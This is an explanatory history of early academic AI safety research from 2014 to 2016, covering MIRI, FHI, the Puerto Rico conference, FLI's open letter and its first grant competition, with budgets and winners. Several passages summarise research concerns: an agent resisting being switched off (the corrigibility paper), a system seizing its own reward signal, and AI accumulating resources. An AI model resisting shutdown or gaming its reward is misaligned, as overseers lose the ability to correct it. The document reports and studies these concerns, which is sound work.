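# The First Universities to Host AI Safety Research, 2014 to 2016

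## What academic work on AI safety existed before 2015?

AI safety is research meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing serious unintended harm. In 2014, nearly everyone who described their work this way belonged to either the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small group at Oxford University, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, outside any university. By 2016, about twenty universities held grants for such research, and Cambridge and the University of California, Berkeley had new centres for it.

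How much academic work existed before that change depends heavily on what one agrees to count.

### Three kinds of work under one label

Some researchers studied superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, because they feared that people would lose control of it. "Corrigibility", a workshop paper by three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, is a typical example. An agent will do worse at almost any task if somebody switches it off, so a capable agent has a reason to prevent that. The four researchers looked for designs that would remove that reason.

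Machine ethics studies how to make machines act on moral standards, mostly machines of the present or near future. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), AI's main scholarly society, held a symposium on it in 2005, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published the book *Moral Machines* in 2008. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) cites Wallach and Allen on a problem that can arise even with machines no smarter than people. If a self-driving car cannot apply a moral standard quickly enough in an emergency, its designers may need an approximation that takes less computation.

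Mainstream computer science also included work on verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, and on control systems that keep behaving acceptably when conditions change. The standard example of verification is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that runs a computer's other programs). Its developers checked the whole kernel against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The 2009 paper on seL4 had thirteen authors, while MIRI began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher. Including even this one paper from a large literature in a count of "AI safety researchers" would therefore add many times the number of MIRI's technical staff.

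AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) states that FHI and MIRI made up almost the whole field in 2014, spending $1.75 million between them. The tally covers groups that called themselves AI safety projects or that others in the field pointed out. It excludes people who worked on verification, control or transparency for other reasons, which is sensible because their relevance was hard to judge and their budgets were hard to find. It also lists ethics research among the functions new to the AI safety community since 2014, although "Moral Machines" had appeared six years before that. The figure therefore measures the self-identified AI safety community reasonably well but is a poor guide to how much relevant research universities were doing.

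In late 2014, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft provided the first funding for a hundred-year Stanford University study of AI's social effects. The study's founding paper listed 18 example research areas. MIRI considered two of these to amount to the problem of controlling a superintelligence, but had not heard when anyone would receive funding to study them (*January 2015 Newsletter*, 2015).

### MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Until 2006, its declared purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI itself. From early 2013, it aimed instead to help start a research field on the technical side of getting good outcomes from very general AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, described the following year in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015).

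MIRI's research was mathematics about idealised agents. One problem was how an AI could prove that an improved version of itself would reason soundly before replacing itself with that version. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so the AI cannot straightforwardly certify a successor that relies on the same proof system. MIRI's researchers looked for ways round this. They also worked on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that an agent has not had time to prove or disprove, and on how an agent should decide when other agents' behaviour is correlated with its own. The agenda included little on deep learning, the neural-network method behind much of the recent progress in AI, which made it less appealing to the people building AI systems.

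By March 2015 MIRI had four full-time technical researchers. It counted 14 technical papers and reports for 2014, one of them a series of blog posts. Its money came from private donors, who gave $1,237,557 that year. About a fifth of this came from the Thiel Foundation, including matching funds for a fundraiser.

As an institute outside a university, MIRI had no students to teach or degrees to award, and it put much of its effort in 2014 into substitutes. It published a guide to its research for people studying alone. It launched MIRIx, a programme that paid for mathematicians and computer scientists to meet locally and work through its agenda. By the time of Muehlhauser's review there were 14 active groups, and around 85 people had attended at least one workshop. MIRI also hosted at least eight researchers in Berkeley for days or weeks at a time. It published 54 interviews with experts,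 then gave interviews a lower priority because the returns seemed to be falling. It largely left others, including FHI, to pitch the subject to grantmakers and policymakers.

MIRI had a reputation problem with academics. Holden Karnofsky, who helped decide grants at Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was a sceptic who later changed his mind. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled that MIRI had almost no endorsements from people with relevant-looking expertise, and that its staff had once thought they might build general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. He had concluded that the experts must have strong counterarguments and were not bothering to state them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he began to suspect that AI researchers were mostly uninterested, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular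 objection in mind. This is second-hand evidence from one city's social circle, but it is consistent with what happened next.

### "Superintelligence"

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, published "Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies" with Oxford University Press in July 2014. He argued that once machines reach roughly human ability, they could quickly become far more capable, and that the first system to do so might be too powerful for anyone to overrule. Its goals would be whatever its makers had managed to specify. Even a harmless-sounding goal could end in catastrophe, because more resources and less interference help with almost any goal. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible follows that goal exactly as specified and converts the Earth into paperclips.

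The argument has weak points. Open Philanthropy staff pointed out in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it requires an AI that acts as an agent, choosing actions by their predicted consequences, across a very wide range of subjects. Narrower systems might change the world first and change the nature of the risk. The staff called the case highly speculative but still thought it worth preparing for.

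Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and thought it made nearly the same argument MIRI had been making for years without much success, only more carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that value alignment (making an AI system pursue what people actually want) was a problem. Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking voiced the general worry in the newspapers. MIRI did less outreach that year, yet attention to its subject grew enormously. Muehlhauser attributed that growth mostly to other people's efforts.

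If the arguments had hardly changed, the most likely reason they got a better hearing is that they now came from an Oxford professor published by a university press, and then from a textbook author. Academics had also paid more attention to the subject than MIRI's isolation suggests. In 2008–09, AAAI convened a panel on long-term AI futures, chaired by Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its members were mostly sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself rapidly and repeatedly, but they wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Both chairmen helped to organise the meeting that brought the two camps together.

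### The Future of Life Institute and the Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new volunteer-run nonprofit in the Boston area, organized that meeting. Its five founders were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the physicist Anthony Aguirre; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March 2014, while FLI's *Our history* gives May, the month of the public launch at MIT. The Future of Humanity Institute, announcing the launch, described FLI's purpose as responsible innovation and the reduction of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

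Less than eight months after the launch, on 2 January 2015, guests began to arrive in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The meeting had 79 participants and three days of talks, all paid for by Tallinn alone, according to *Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2015. The organisers kept the press out and let nobody repeat another person's remarks without permission. These rules presumably helped people who were afraid of looking unserious, but they also limited the public record to a programme, some slides and the documents that followed.

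The programme, in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), suggests how FLI made the subject respectable. The scientific organising committee had six professors, including Russell, Selman and Tegmark, and five members from companies: the three founders of DeepMind, Horvitz of Microsoft and Peter Norvig of Google. Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, a year earlier. Nobody from MIRI or FHI was on the committee. After a morning of overview talks, there were four sessions, on the economy, how and when human-level AI might arrive, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Bostrom spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, alongside Selman, Tallinn and Musk, and Yudkowsky was on its panel. The sessions on the economy and on law gave several economists and law professors a reason to attend that had nothing to do with superintelligence.

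The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also lists doctoral students among the guests, including Paul Christiano and Nicholas Hay of Berkeley and Owain Evans of MIT. They mattered because the field had perhaps a dozen specialists and needed people who had not yet chosen a subject.

### The open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced an open letter on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). The letter, which FLI keeps online as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (FLI, 2015), is mild. It recommends more research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It does not mention superintelligence or extinction.

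Russell signed the letter first, followed by Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the leading figures in deep learning, were among the first fifteen. The Future of Humanity Institute soon reported more than 5,000 signatures, and FLI put the number at over 8,600 in its annual report. Not all the signatories were AI researchers. When AAAI's magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor noted that they included artists, filmmakers and health-care workers.

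It is hard to say what the experts who signed the letter meant by it. Open Philanthropy's staff were unsure whether the signatories thought loss of control over advanced AI was worth researching. The staff reasoned that if the signatories did, that was a reason to take the problem seriously, and if they did not, they had signed without engaging with the question, which was also worrying. This reasoning would justify concern whatever the signatories believed, so it is little help in judging expert opinion. The letter did make it safe for computer scientists to be publicly associated with the topic.

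### What the research priorities document asked for

The letter came with a longer document that gave examples of the research it recommended. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of FHI drafted it, with comments from many of those at the conference, and a version under the title *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) carries the date 23 January. Its short-term half covers economics (which jobs will machines take, and when?), law and ethics (who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone?) and computer science. Russell and colleagues divided the computer science into four problems:

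| Problem | The question behind it |
|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its formal specification? |
| Validity | Could it meet the specification and still do harm? |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? |
| Control | Can people correct it once it is running? |

The difference between the first two is central to the document. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The theorem can be true and the system still harmful, either because φ fails in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. The document's example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump and clean up the same dirt forever. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition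 of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

The long-term half uses the same four headings but covers machines that would surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Under verification, it lists the Gödel problem for self-modifying systems. Under validity, it proposes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers an agent's goals from its behavior, as a possible substitute for writing human values down. It also warns that a very capable system trained on rewards might seize control of its own reward signal. Under security, it suggests "containers" to hold systems that nobody yet trusts. Under control, it calls for work on corrigible agents and on the conditions under which an AI would start to accumulate resources. This half cites at least six of MIRI's technical reports, although the institute had struggled to get academics to read its work.

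Russell and colleagues argued for funding this research by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their homes without expecting a fire, and likewise the chance of human-level AI need only be non-negligible to justify some spending. The comparison supports only a modest budget, which is all they requested, because it does not show whether research done in 2015 would still be useful when such machines arrived.

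The document places seL4, Wallach and Allen's book and "Corrigibility" within a single agenda. FLI based a grant competition on that agenda, and specialists in software proofs, machine ethics and superintelligence could all apply. Most of the money came from a $10 million donation that Musk announced after the conference.

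## How did the first competition for AI safety grants work?

Musk announced the donation on 15 January 2015, four days after FLI announced the open letter, and gave the letter as his reason. He pointed out that leading researchers in the field were calling AI safety important (Kumar, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, 2015). FLI planned to give away about $6 million in a first competition and keep the other $4 million for whichever areas looked most promising afterwards. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Musk advised, expected most of the money to go to technical research on AI and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015).

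### The call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its call for proposals on 22 January. The text, which survives as *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offers two kinds of grant. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would each pay a small team for one piece of research lasting up to three years. Centre grants of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million would each found a standing research group. FLI wanted centres only on AI policy, including forecasts of how AI would develop. It expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, 15% on education, and 15% on law, ethics and economics combined. A fifth of the $6 million was $1.2 million, enough for one or two centres at most.

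Proposals had to aim at making AI "more robust and/or beneficial", not more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable, but near-term work also qualified if it looked like a first step towards such research. Reviewers then judged each proposal by its expected benefit per dollar, so they could support a project that was unlikely to succeed if its potential benefit was large enough.

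FLI also wanted to fund research that would not happen otherwise. It warned that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA or a corporate laboratory, and vice versa. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) includes a question from an imaginary researcher who hopes to repackage a mainstream research programme to fit the call. FLI called this "fishing for money" and said it would refuse such proposals and stop paying for any it had funded by mistake.

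The rules on who could apply were loose. A principal investigator, who leads a grant and answers for it, needed no particular qualifications or earlier publications on the subject. Independent researchers could apply if they found an institution to administer the money. An investigator at a university needed signatures from the head of department and from a host whose post would outlast the grant. This allowed people without permanent jobs to lead projects, and Paul Christiano, the Berkeley doctoral student who had been in Puerto Rico, won a grant in his own name. Applicants outside the United States were eligible if their institutions proved that they were equivalent to an American nonprofit.

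### Two rounds of review

In the first round, applicants for project grants had to send only a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget of at most 200 words and a CV by 1 March, 38 days after the call. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* at the end of March that about 300 teams had applied, for a total of about $100 million, and that FLI had invited roughly the strongest quarter to continue. These teams, about 75 in all, had until 17 May to write a full proposal of up to 15 single-spaced pages (20 for a centre) with a detailed budget.

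The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept its outside reviewers anonymous, as scientific funders usually do. It described the first-round reviewers as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors, with a few people from industry. FLI reported 16 grant reviewers in its annual report. A panel met in late June to rank the full proposals and adjust budgets, and FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July.

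The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, rather than FLI, paid the winners from a donor-advised fund that held Musk's money. In such a fund, a charity holds the money and makes the grants, while someone else recommends the recipients. The foundation dealt with the universities' grants offices, and FLI followed the research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015), payments were due to begin on 1 September, and the longest grants would end in August 2018.

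By FLI's final count, applicants asked for $105 million, an average of $350,000 each. About one in eight won a grant. Roughly one in four passed the first round, and roughly half of those were then funded. FLI's annual report gives the total awarded as $7.1 million, but the 37 awards it lists add up to $6,704,830, or about 6% of the money requested. The larger figure is close to the $7,186,000 available from Musk and Open Philanthropy together, so it may reflect the budget rather than the awards.

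### What the university could keep

FLI allowed at most 15% for overhead, the part of a grant that the host university takes for buildings and administration. The call doesn't specify what the 15% is a percentage of, but it was probably direct costs, such as salaries, travel and supplies for the research itself. The Sloan, Templeton and Russell Sage foundations also capped overhead at 15% of direct costs, according to a list of sponsors' rules at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (2016). Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities to 10% of direct costs.

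Federal agencies pay much more. Each American university negotiates a rate with the government, which applies it to direct costs minus certain items, such as expensive equipment, patient care and large subcontracts. *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025) covers more than 350 institutions with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Their negotiated rates averaged 58%, but the exclusions and some caps reduced what NIH paid to 42% of direct costs. Berkeley's negotiated rate for 2015–16 was 57%, according to the University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025).

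If overhead is a fraction *r* of direct costs, an award of total size *T* leaves *T* / (1 + *r*) for the research. For a $200,000 award:

| Overhead, as a share of direct costs | Left for research | Kept by the university |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (FLI's cap) | $173,913 | $26,087 |
| 42% (what NIH pays on average) | $140,845 | $59,155 |
| 57% (Berkeley's rate, with no exclusions) | $127,389 | $72,611 |

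If FLI meant 15% of the whole award, $170,000 would be left for research, which is hardly different. An AI project that spends mainly on salaries has few of the excluded items, so its federal overhead would probably fall between the last two rows. At Berkeley's full rate, a federal grant would have to be about $273,000 to pay for the same research as $200,000 from FLI.

The cap therefore helped researchers but left universities to find the rest of their running costs elsewhere. It does not seem to have been a serious obstacle. According to Stanford University's *Facility and Administrative (Indirect Cost) Waiver Request Form*, the university normally accepted a US charitable foundation's published limit without a special waiver. FLI also offered to find another organisation to administer a grant if a university objected. However, the call left some applicants unsure whether or when to negotiate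 with their own institution.

### Why short projects left money unspent

Musk's donation also required FLI to spend the $6 million evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy, which then shared staff with the charity evaluator GiveWell, added money of its own and explained why in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). According to that account, applicants could propose projects of one, two or three years and mostly wanted the same amount each year, so any project shorter than three years left money unassigned in the later years.

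Suppose a fund has $300,000 and must spend $100,000 a year. Its panel picks project A, which needs $50,000 a year for three years, and project B, which needs $50,000 for one year.

| Year | Must spend | Project A | Project B | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 | – | $50,000 |
| 3 | $100,000 | $50,000 | – | $50,000 |

A third of the money cannot be spent. Project C also needs $50,000 a year for three years, but the fund cannot support it because all the projects start together and the first year's money is already committed. If an outside donor with no such restriction pays for B, Project C can take B's place in the first year and continue through the other two, and the fund spends everything. The donor's $50,000 therefore allows the fund to support a $150,000 project.

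Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 served the same purpose as the donor's money. Its staff also asked applicants with one-year and two-year projects whether they could spread the same work over a longer period, and many agreed. In the example, B would take about $16,700 a year for three years, which would leave no gap.

The restriction continued to cause trouble after the awards, because FLI had to issue its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants. In April 2017, Open Philanthropy concluded that real multi-year grants would have made it easier for researchers to plan hires and get their universities to approve them. FLI had also told applicants that a committee would read the progress reports each year and would probably end some grants, cut others and offer a few more money. This let FLI stop paying for work that had drifted off the subject, but an investigator who wanted to hire a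 doctoral student for three years could promise only one year of funding.

### Pressure to ask for less

Between the rounds, the reviewers advised FLI to favour small budgets, and FLI passed this on to the finalists. FLI told them, in an email that GiveWell reproduces, that it expected "a much higher success rate" for projects of $250,000 than for projects of $500,000, and another significant increase at $100,000. "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget," FLI added. It had advertised project grants of $100,000 to $500,000, so finalists learned only after the first round that requests in the upper half of that range had little chance.

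The awards were consistent with the advice. Of the 32 project grants, 10 were below the advertised minimum of $100,000, and the median was about $130,000. The largest grant, $342,727, was smaller than the average request across all 300 applications, although requests for whole centres raised that average.

There was a reasonable case for spreading the money thinly, since nobody knew which research directions would matter and even a small grant might draw a new research group into the field. But small grants limit what a group can take on. Open Philanthropy's staff noticed in 2017 that many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than they would expect a single graduate student to cost. They were "somewhat surprised" and planned to find out why. The email to finalists is surely a large part of the reason.

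By then the staff had also become more worried about proposals that nominally addressed safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway, which FLI had tried to rule out. Low budgets probably made this harder to prevent. A grant too small to support one full-time person has to pay for part of the time of someone whose other funding is for a different project, and a funder cannot easily tell where one project stops and the other begins.

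### What Open Philanthropy's staff contributed

Open Philanthropy had followed the competition from the start so that it could add money if good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. At the June panel meeting it settled on $1,186,000, which was enough to fund every proposal the panel put in its strongest group.

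Prospective donors do not usually get such close access to the selection process, and that access was a major reason Open Philanthropy considered the grant. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round, and 10 did. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that those 10 would not have advanced without him. Four of them won grants, four lost, and the other two either lost or withdrew.

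Open Philanthropy took the four successes as a sign that Amodei's presence had helped, but the evidence is weak. Four in ten is a little below the success rate for all finalists, which is respectable for proposals that were nearly rejected in the first round. However, Amodei seems to have attended the final discussions too, and may have argued for these proposals again.

Lempel's contribution was mostly practical. He helped design the final budgets, including the rearrangements for the three-year rule, and Open Philanthropy thought that about ten projects would have lost some value without his help. He also told FLI that applicants were complaining about the overhead rules, the make-up of the review panel and the decision to make smaller grants. He thought the involvement as a whole had been worth the money, but he was less sure it had been worth the great deal of his time it took.

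In August 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the competition would have funded the additional projects without its contribution. In 2017 it wrote more cautiously that about eight of the 37 winners had been below the funding line when it decided to contribute, but that the panel might have funded some of these anyway by cutting other people's grants. This is quite plausible, given how hard FLI was already pressing applicants to lower their budgets.

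### How well the competition ran

Open Philanthropy assessed the competition favourably in August 2015. Its staff thought that FLI had organised the Puerto Rico meeting quickly, and that the competition had attracted many good proposals despite its unusual topic and short deadlines. They thought that the panel was strong and had judged on quality, without favouring either mainstream academics or people already in AI safety. They also liked the variety of the winning projects, because it was too early to know which approach would be useful. Open Philanthropy was a funder of the competition and had helped to run it, and FLI's staff reviewed the assessment before publication, so the criticisms are more informative than the praise.

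Most of the criticisms stemmed from haste. Open Philanthropy thought FLI should have planned further ahead, allowed more time and consulted people who had run grant competitions in AI. Some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. Others had begun to doubt that the modest grants were worth a long proposal, and several told Open Philanthropy's staff that they might withdraw.

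GiveWell's page records that strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between the rounds, and that deep learning and other cutting-edge topics were somewhat under-represented among the winners. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions a deep network. Open Philanthropy suspected that pressure on budgets was partly to blame for both problems, but it had little evidence, because the applicants it had spoken to about withdrawing all stayed in and it never had the chance to ask the ones who left.

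Other rules may also have put off deep-learning researchers. FLI said it could not pay for expensive equipment or computing facilities, and it discouraged proposals for work that a corporate laboratory might fund, at a time when technology companies were investing heavily in deep learning. Whatever the cause, the first competition had limited success in reaching deep learning, the part of AI that was advancing fastest.

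Open Philanthropy also sometimes found it awkward to work with FLI, because FLI was asking it for money while advising it on which proposals deserved funding. Before the second round, FLI polled its reviewers to estimate the number of high-quality proposals. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals themselves, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected from the estimate. They also considered FLI's reliance on volunteers somewhat risky, although it kept costs low. They blamed themselves for a misunderstanding over the press release, because they had not told FLI that they expected more time to review it.

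FLI changed several parts of this process when it ran a second competition with money from the same donation. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) gave applicants 67 days to write a first proposal instead of 38, and reviewers 72 days to judge the full ones instead of 45. FLI lowered the advertised range to between $50,000 and $400,000, much closer to what it had paid in 2015, and supplied a list of specific problems that safety researchers wanted solved. It kept the 15% cap on overhead but narrowed the subject to AI that could outperform people at all cognitive tasks. The competition was also smaller. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million and FLI awarded $2 million. That was about 4% of the money requested, a lower share than in 2015.

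## Which universities won the 2015 grants, and for what research?

The 37 grants awarded in 2015 went to 20 universities, the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA and five nonprofits. The amounts below come from the Future of Life Institute's annual report, which lists one host institution for each principal investigator.

| Host | Awards | Amount | Investigators and subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 3 | $1,852,212 | Bostrom, AI strategy centre ($1,500,000); Evans, learning human values ($227,212); Wooldridge, code of ethics for AI research ($125,000) |
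| Stanford | 5 | $770,341 | Liang, failure detection ($255,160); Ermon, reasoning with guarantees ($250,000); Aiken, verified software ($100,813); Steinhardt, summer school ($88,050); Webb, economics of automation ($76,318) |
| Carnegie Mellon | 2 | $400,000 | Platzer, verification; Veloso, explanation ($200,000 each) |
| UC Berkeley | 2 | $392,727 | Russell, value alignment ($342,727); Christiano, human oversight ($50,000) |
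| Padova | 1 | $275,000 | Rossi, ethical constraints on group decisions |
| Duke | 1 | $200,000 | Conitzer, moral judgement |
| Harvard | 1 | $200,000 | Parkes, economic rules for interacting AIs |
| Michigan | 1 | $200,000 | Wellman, trading algorithms |
| Oregon State | 1 | $200,000 | Dietterich, unfamiliar inputs |
| Washington | 1 | $200,000 | Weld, harmful side effects |
| IDSIA | 1 | $196,650 | Steunebrink, self-modifying systems |
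| Yale | 1 | $180,000 | Wallach, workshops |
| Denver | 1 | $136,918 | Roff, autonomous weapons |
| Illinois at Chicago | 1 | $134,247 | Ziebart, cautious prediction |
| Georgia Tech | 1 | $121,642 | Li, errors of deep networks |
| The New School | 1 | $116,974 | Asaro, legal liability |
| Melbourne | 1 | $98,532 | Rubinstein, attacks on learning systems |
| Colorado | 1 | $98,400 | Herd, brain-like motivation |
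| Cambridge | 2 | $86,750 | Weller, agents that police other agents ($50,000); Ramana Kumar, self-reference ($36,750) |
| Rice | 1 | $69,000 | Vardi, meeting on the future of work |
| Cornell | 1 | $24,950 | Selman, feasibility of superhuman AI |
| MIRI | 2 | $299,310 | Fallenstein, aligning superintelligence ($250,000); Grace, forecasting ($49,310) |
| Theiss Research | 2 | $119,750 | Ouyang, helpful programming tools ($99,750); Sotala, human-like concepts ($20,000) |
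| Centre for Effective Altruism | 1 | $119,670 | Cotton-Barratt, research priorities |
| Center for Applied Rationality | 1 | $111,757 | Salamon, workshop for AI students |
| Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | 1 | $100,000 | Baum, paths to superintelligence |
| **Total** | **37** | **$6,704,830** | |

Universities won 29 awards worth $5,757,693, or 86% of the money. About a quarter of that sum was Bostrom's centre grant, which Oxford was to share with Cambridge, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Excluding that grant, Stanford received the most, more than twice as much as Oxford.

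Some of the work happened away from the listed host. Kaj Sotala's $20,000 grant went through Theiss Research, but the Future of Life Institute later described him as a researcher in Finland. Yale's only award paid for three workshops run by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State, and Rice's paid for a one-day meeting in Washington. The other 18 universities received money for research projects.

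The nonprofits' seven awards totalled $750,487. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) also counts eight grants to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy's staff thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects without the competition, so these grants probably added less new research than those that drew in outsiders.

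### Four different totals

Besides the $7.1 million in its annual report, the Future of Life Institute has published two other totals, neither of which matches the sum of the awards. The institute's announcement of the winners, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gives "about $7 million". (The $11 million in the title is Musk's whole donation plus Open Philanthropy's contribution.) Its current page on the competition, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

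FLI does not explain the differences in any of these places. If the two higher figures reflect the budget, the lowest could be what FLI eventually paid, since the listed amounts were only recommendations and the yearly reviews could reduce them. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, including about $2.6 million (89%) on research grants. Most of those grant payments were first instalments.

### What an award could pay for

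FLI let researchers spend project grants on salaries for students and postdocs, summer pay for professors, relief from teaching, travel and modest equipment. The median project grant was about $130,000. Over three years, that came to about $43,000 a year, less than three-quarters of what Open Philanthropy's staff expected one graduate student to cost. Spent in one year, the grant could have paid for a student or a postdoc.

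Katja Grace ran AI Impacts, a MIRI project on when and how advanced AI might arrive. In *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015), she reported that her $49,310 grant and another $8,700 from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, plus a little for workshops and the website.

Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, received one of the largest project grants in 2015. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and three graduate students, or about $334,000 a year. At that rate, his 2015 grant would have lasted about nine months.

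A small grant could still help someone whose university already paid their salary. It could pay for a professor to spend a summer on a new subject, or for a student to work on it for a year. Uncertainty about renewal was harder to manage. Thomas Dietterich's team at Oregon State was planning its second year in 2016 "if the grant is renewed" (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*).

### Superintelligence or ordinary reliability?

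FLI had promised priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable. In the summaries and abstracts that FLI published, 11 of the 32 project leaders discussed machines that equal or surpass people in all areas. This is a rough measure of how many winners had such AI in mind. The groups below are approximate, since several projects would fit in two of them.

| Subject | Project grants | Amount | Discussed human-level or superhuman AI |
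|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what people want | 5 | $739,689 | 1 |
| Failures, unfamiliar inputs and attacks | 5 | $809,581 | 0 |
| Proofs and guarantees | 3 | $550,813 | 0 |
| Ethical constraints | 4 | $725,000 | 1 |
| Explanation | 1 | $200,000 | 0 |
| Self-modifying and highly capable systems | 4 | $581,800 | 4 |
| Law, professional ethics, weapons and economics | 6 | $855,210 | 1 |
| Forecasting and research priorities | 4 | $293,930 | 4 |
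| **Total** | **32** | **$4,756,023** | **11** |

The eleven projects received $1,393,457, or 29% of the project money. Together, they and Bostrom's centre, which was explicitly about AI that exceeds human abilities, received 46% of the combined project and centre money.

I would not put much weight on any single entry. An applicant could mention superintelligence in one clause to please the reviewers, and Paul Christiano, whose project was clearly about very capable systems, did not use such terms. But it is fairly clear overall that most of the computer scientists proposed to make ordinary systems more reliable.

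Dietterich preferred that emphasis. In an Oregon State University news release about Musk's donation, he said that the realistic risks were mistakes, breakdowns and cyber attacks, and that machines that become self-aware and try to exterminate people were closer to science fiction. "The biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work," he said. He disagreed only partly with Bostrom and Russell, who did not think a machine had to become self-aware to be dangerous. Still, he won $200,000 without sharing the worry that had prompted Musk's gift.

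### Learning what people want

Russell's project was the largest. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) reports that Russell compares a robot with a badly chosen objective to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Since nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, Russell wanted machines to learn it from people's behaviour.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts optimally and looks for an objective that would explain her actions. This is not quite what a household robot needs. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for her, not to want coffee itself. She may also want to teach the robot, and her best action then could differ from what she would do alone.

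Russell therefore proposed a cooperative version, in the form of a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which can be written

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where *s* is the state of the world, *a_H* and *a_R* are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her. It has a reason to learn, because it cannot maximise the reward well without knowing θ. The weak point is the list of possibilities. If the robot gives the true θ a probability of zero at the start, no amount of observation will correct it.

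The abstract of the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* adds a second problem, that people and machines can compute only so much. A machine has to separate what people want from what they are able to achieve. It should not conclude from humanity's failure to cure cancer that people don't mind the disease. It also has to decide how long to think about the right action when delay does harm.

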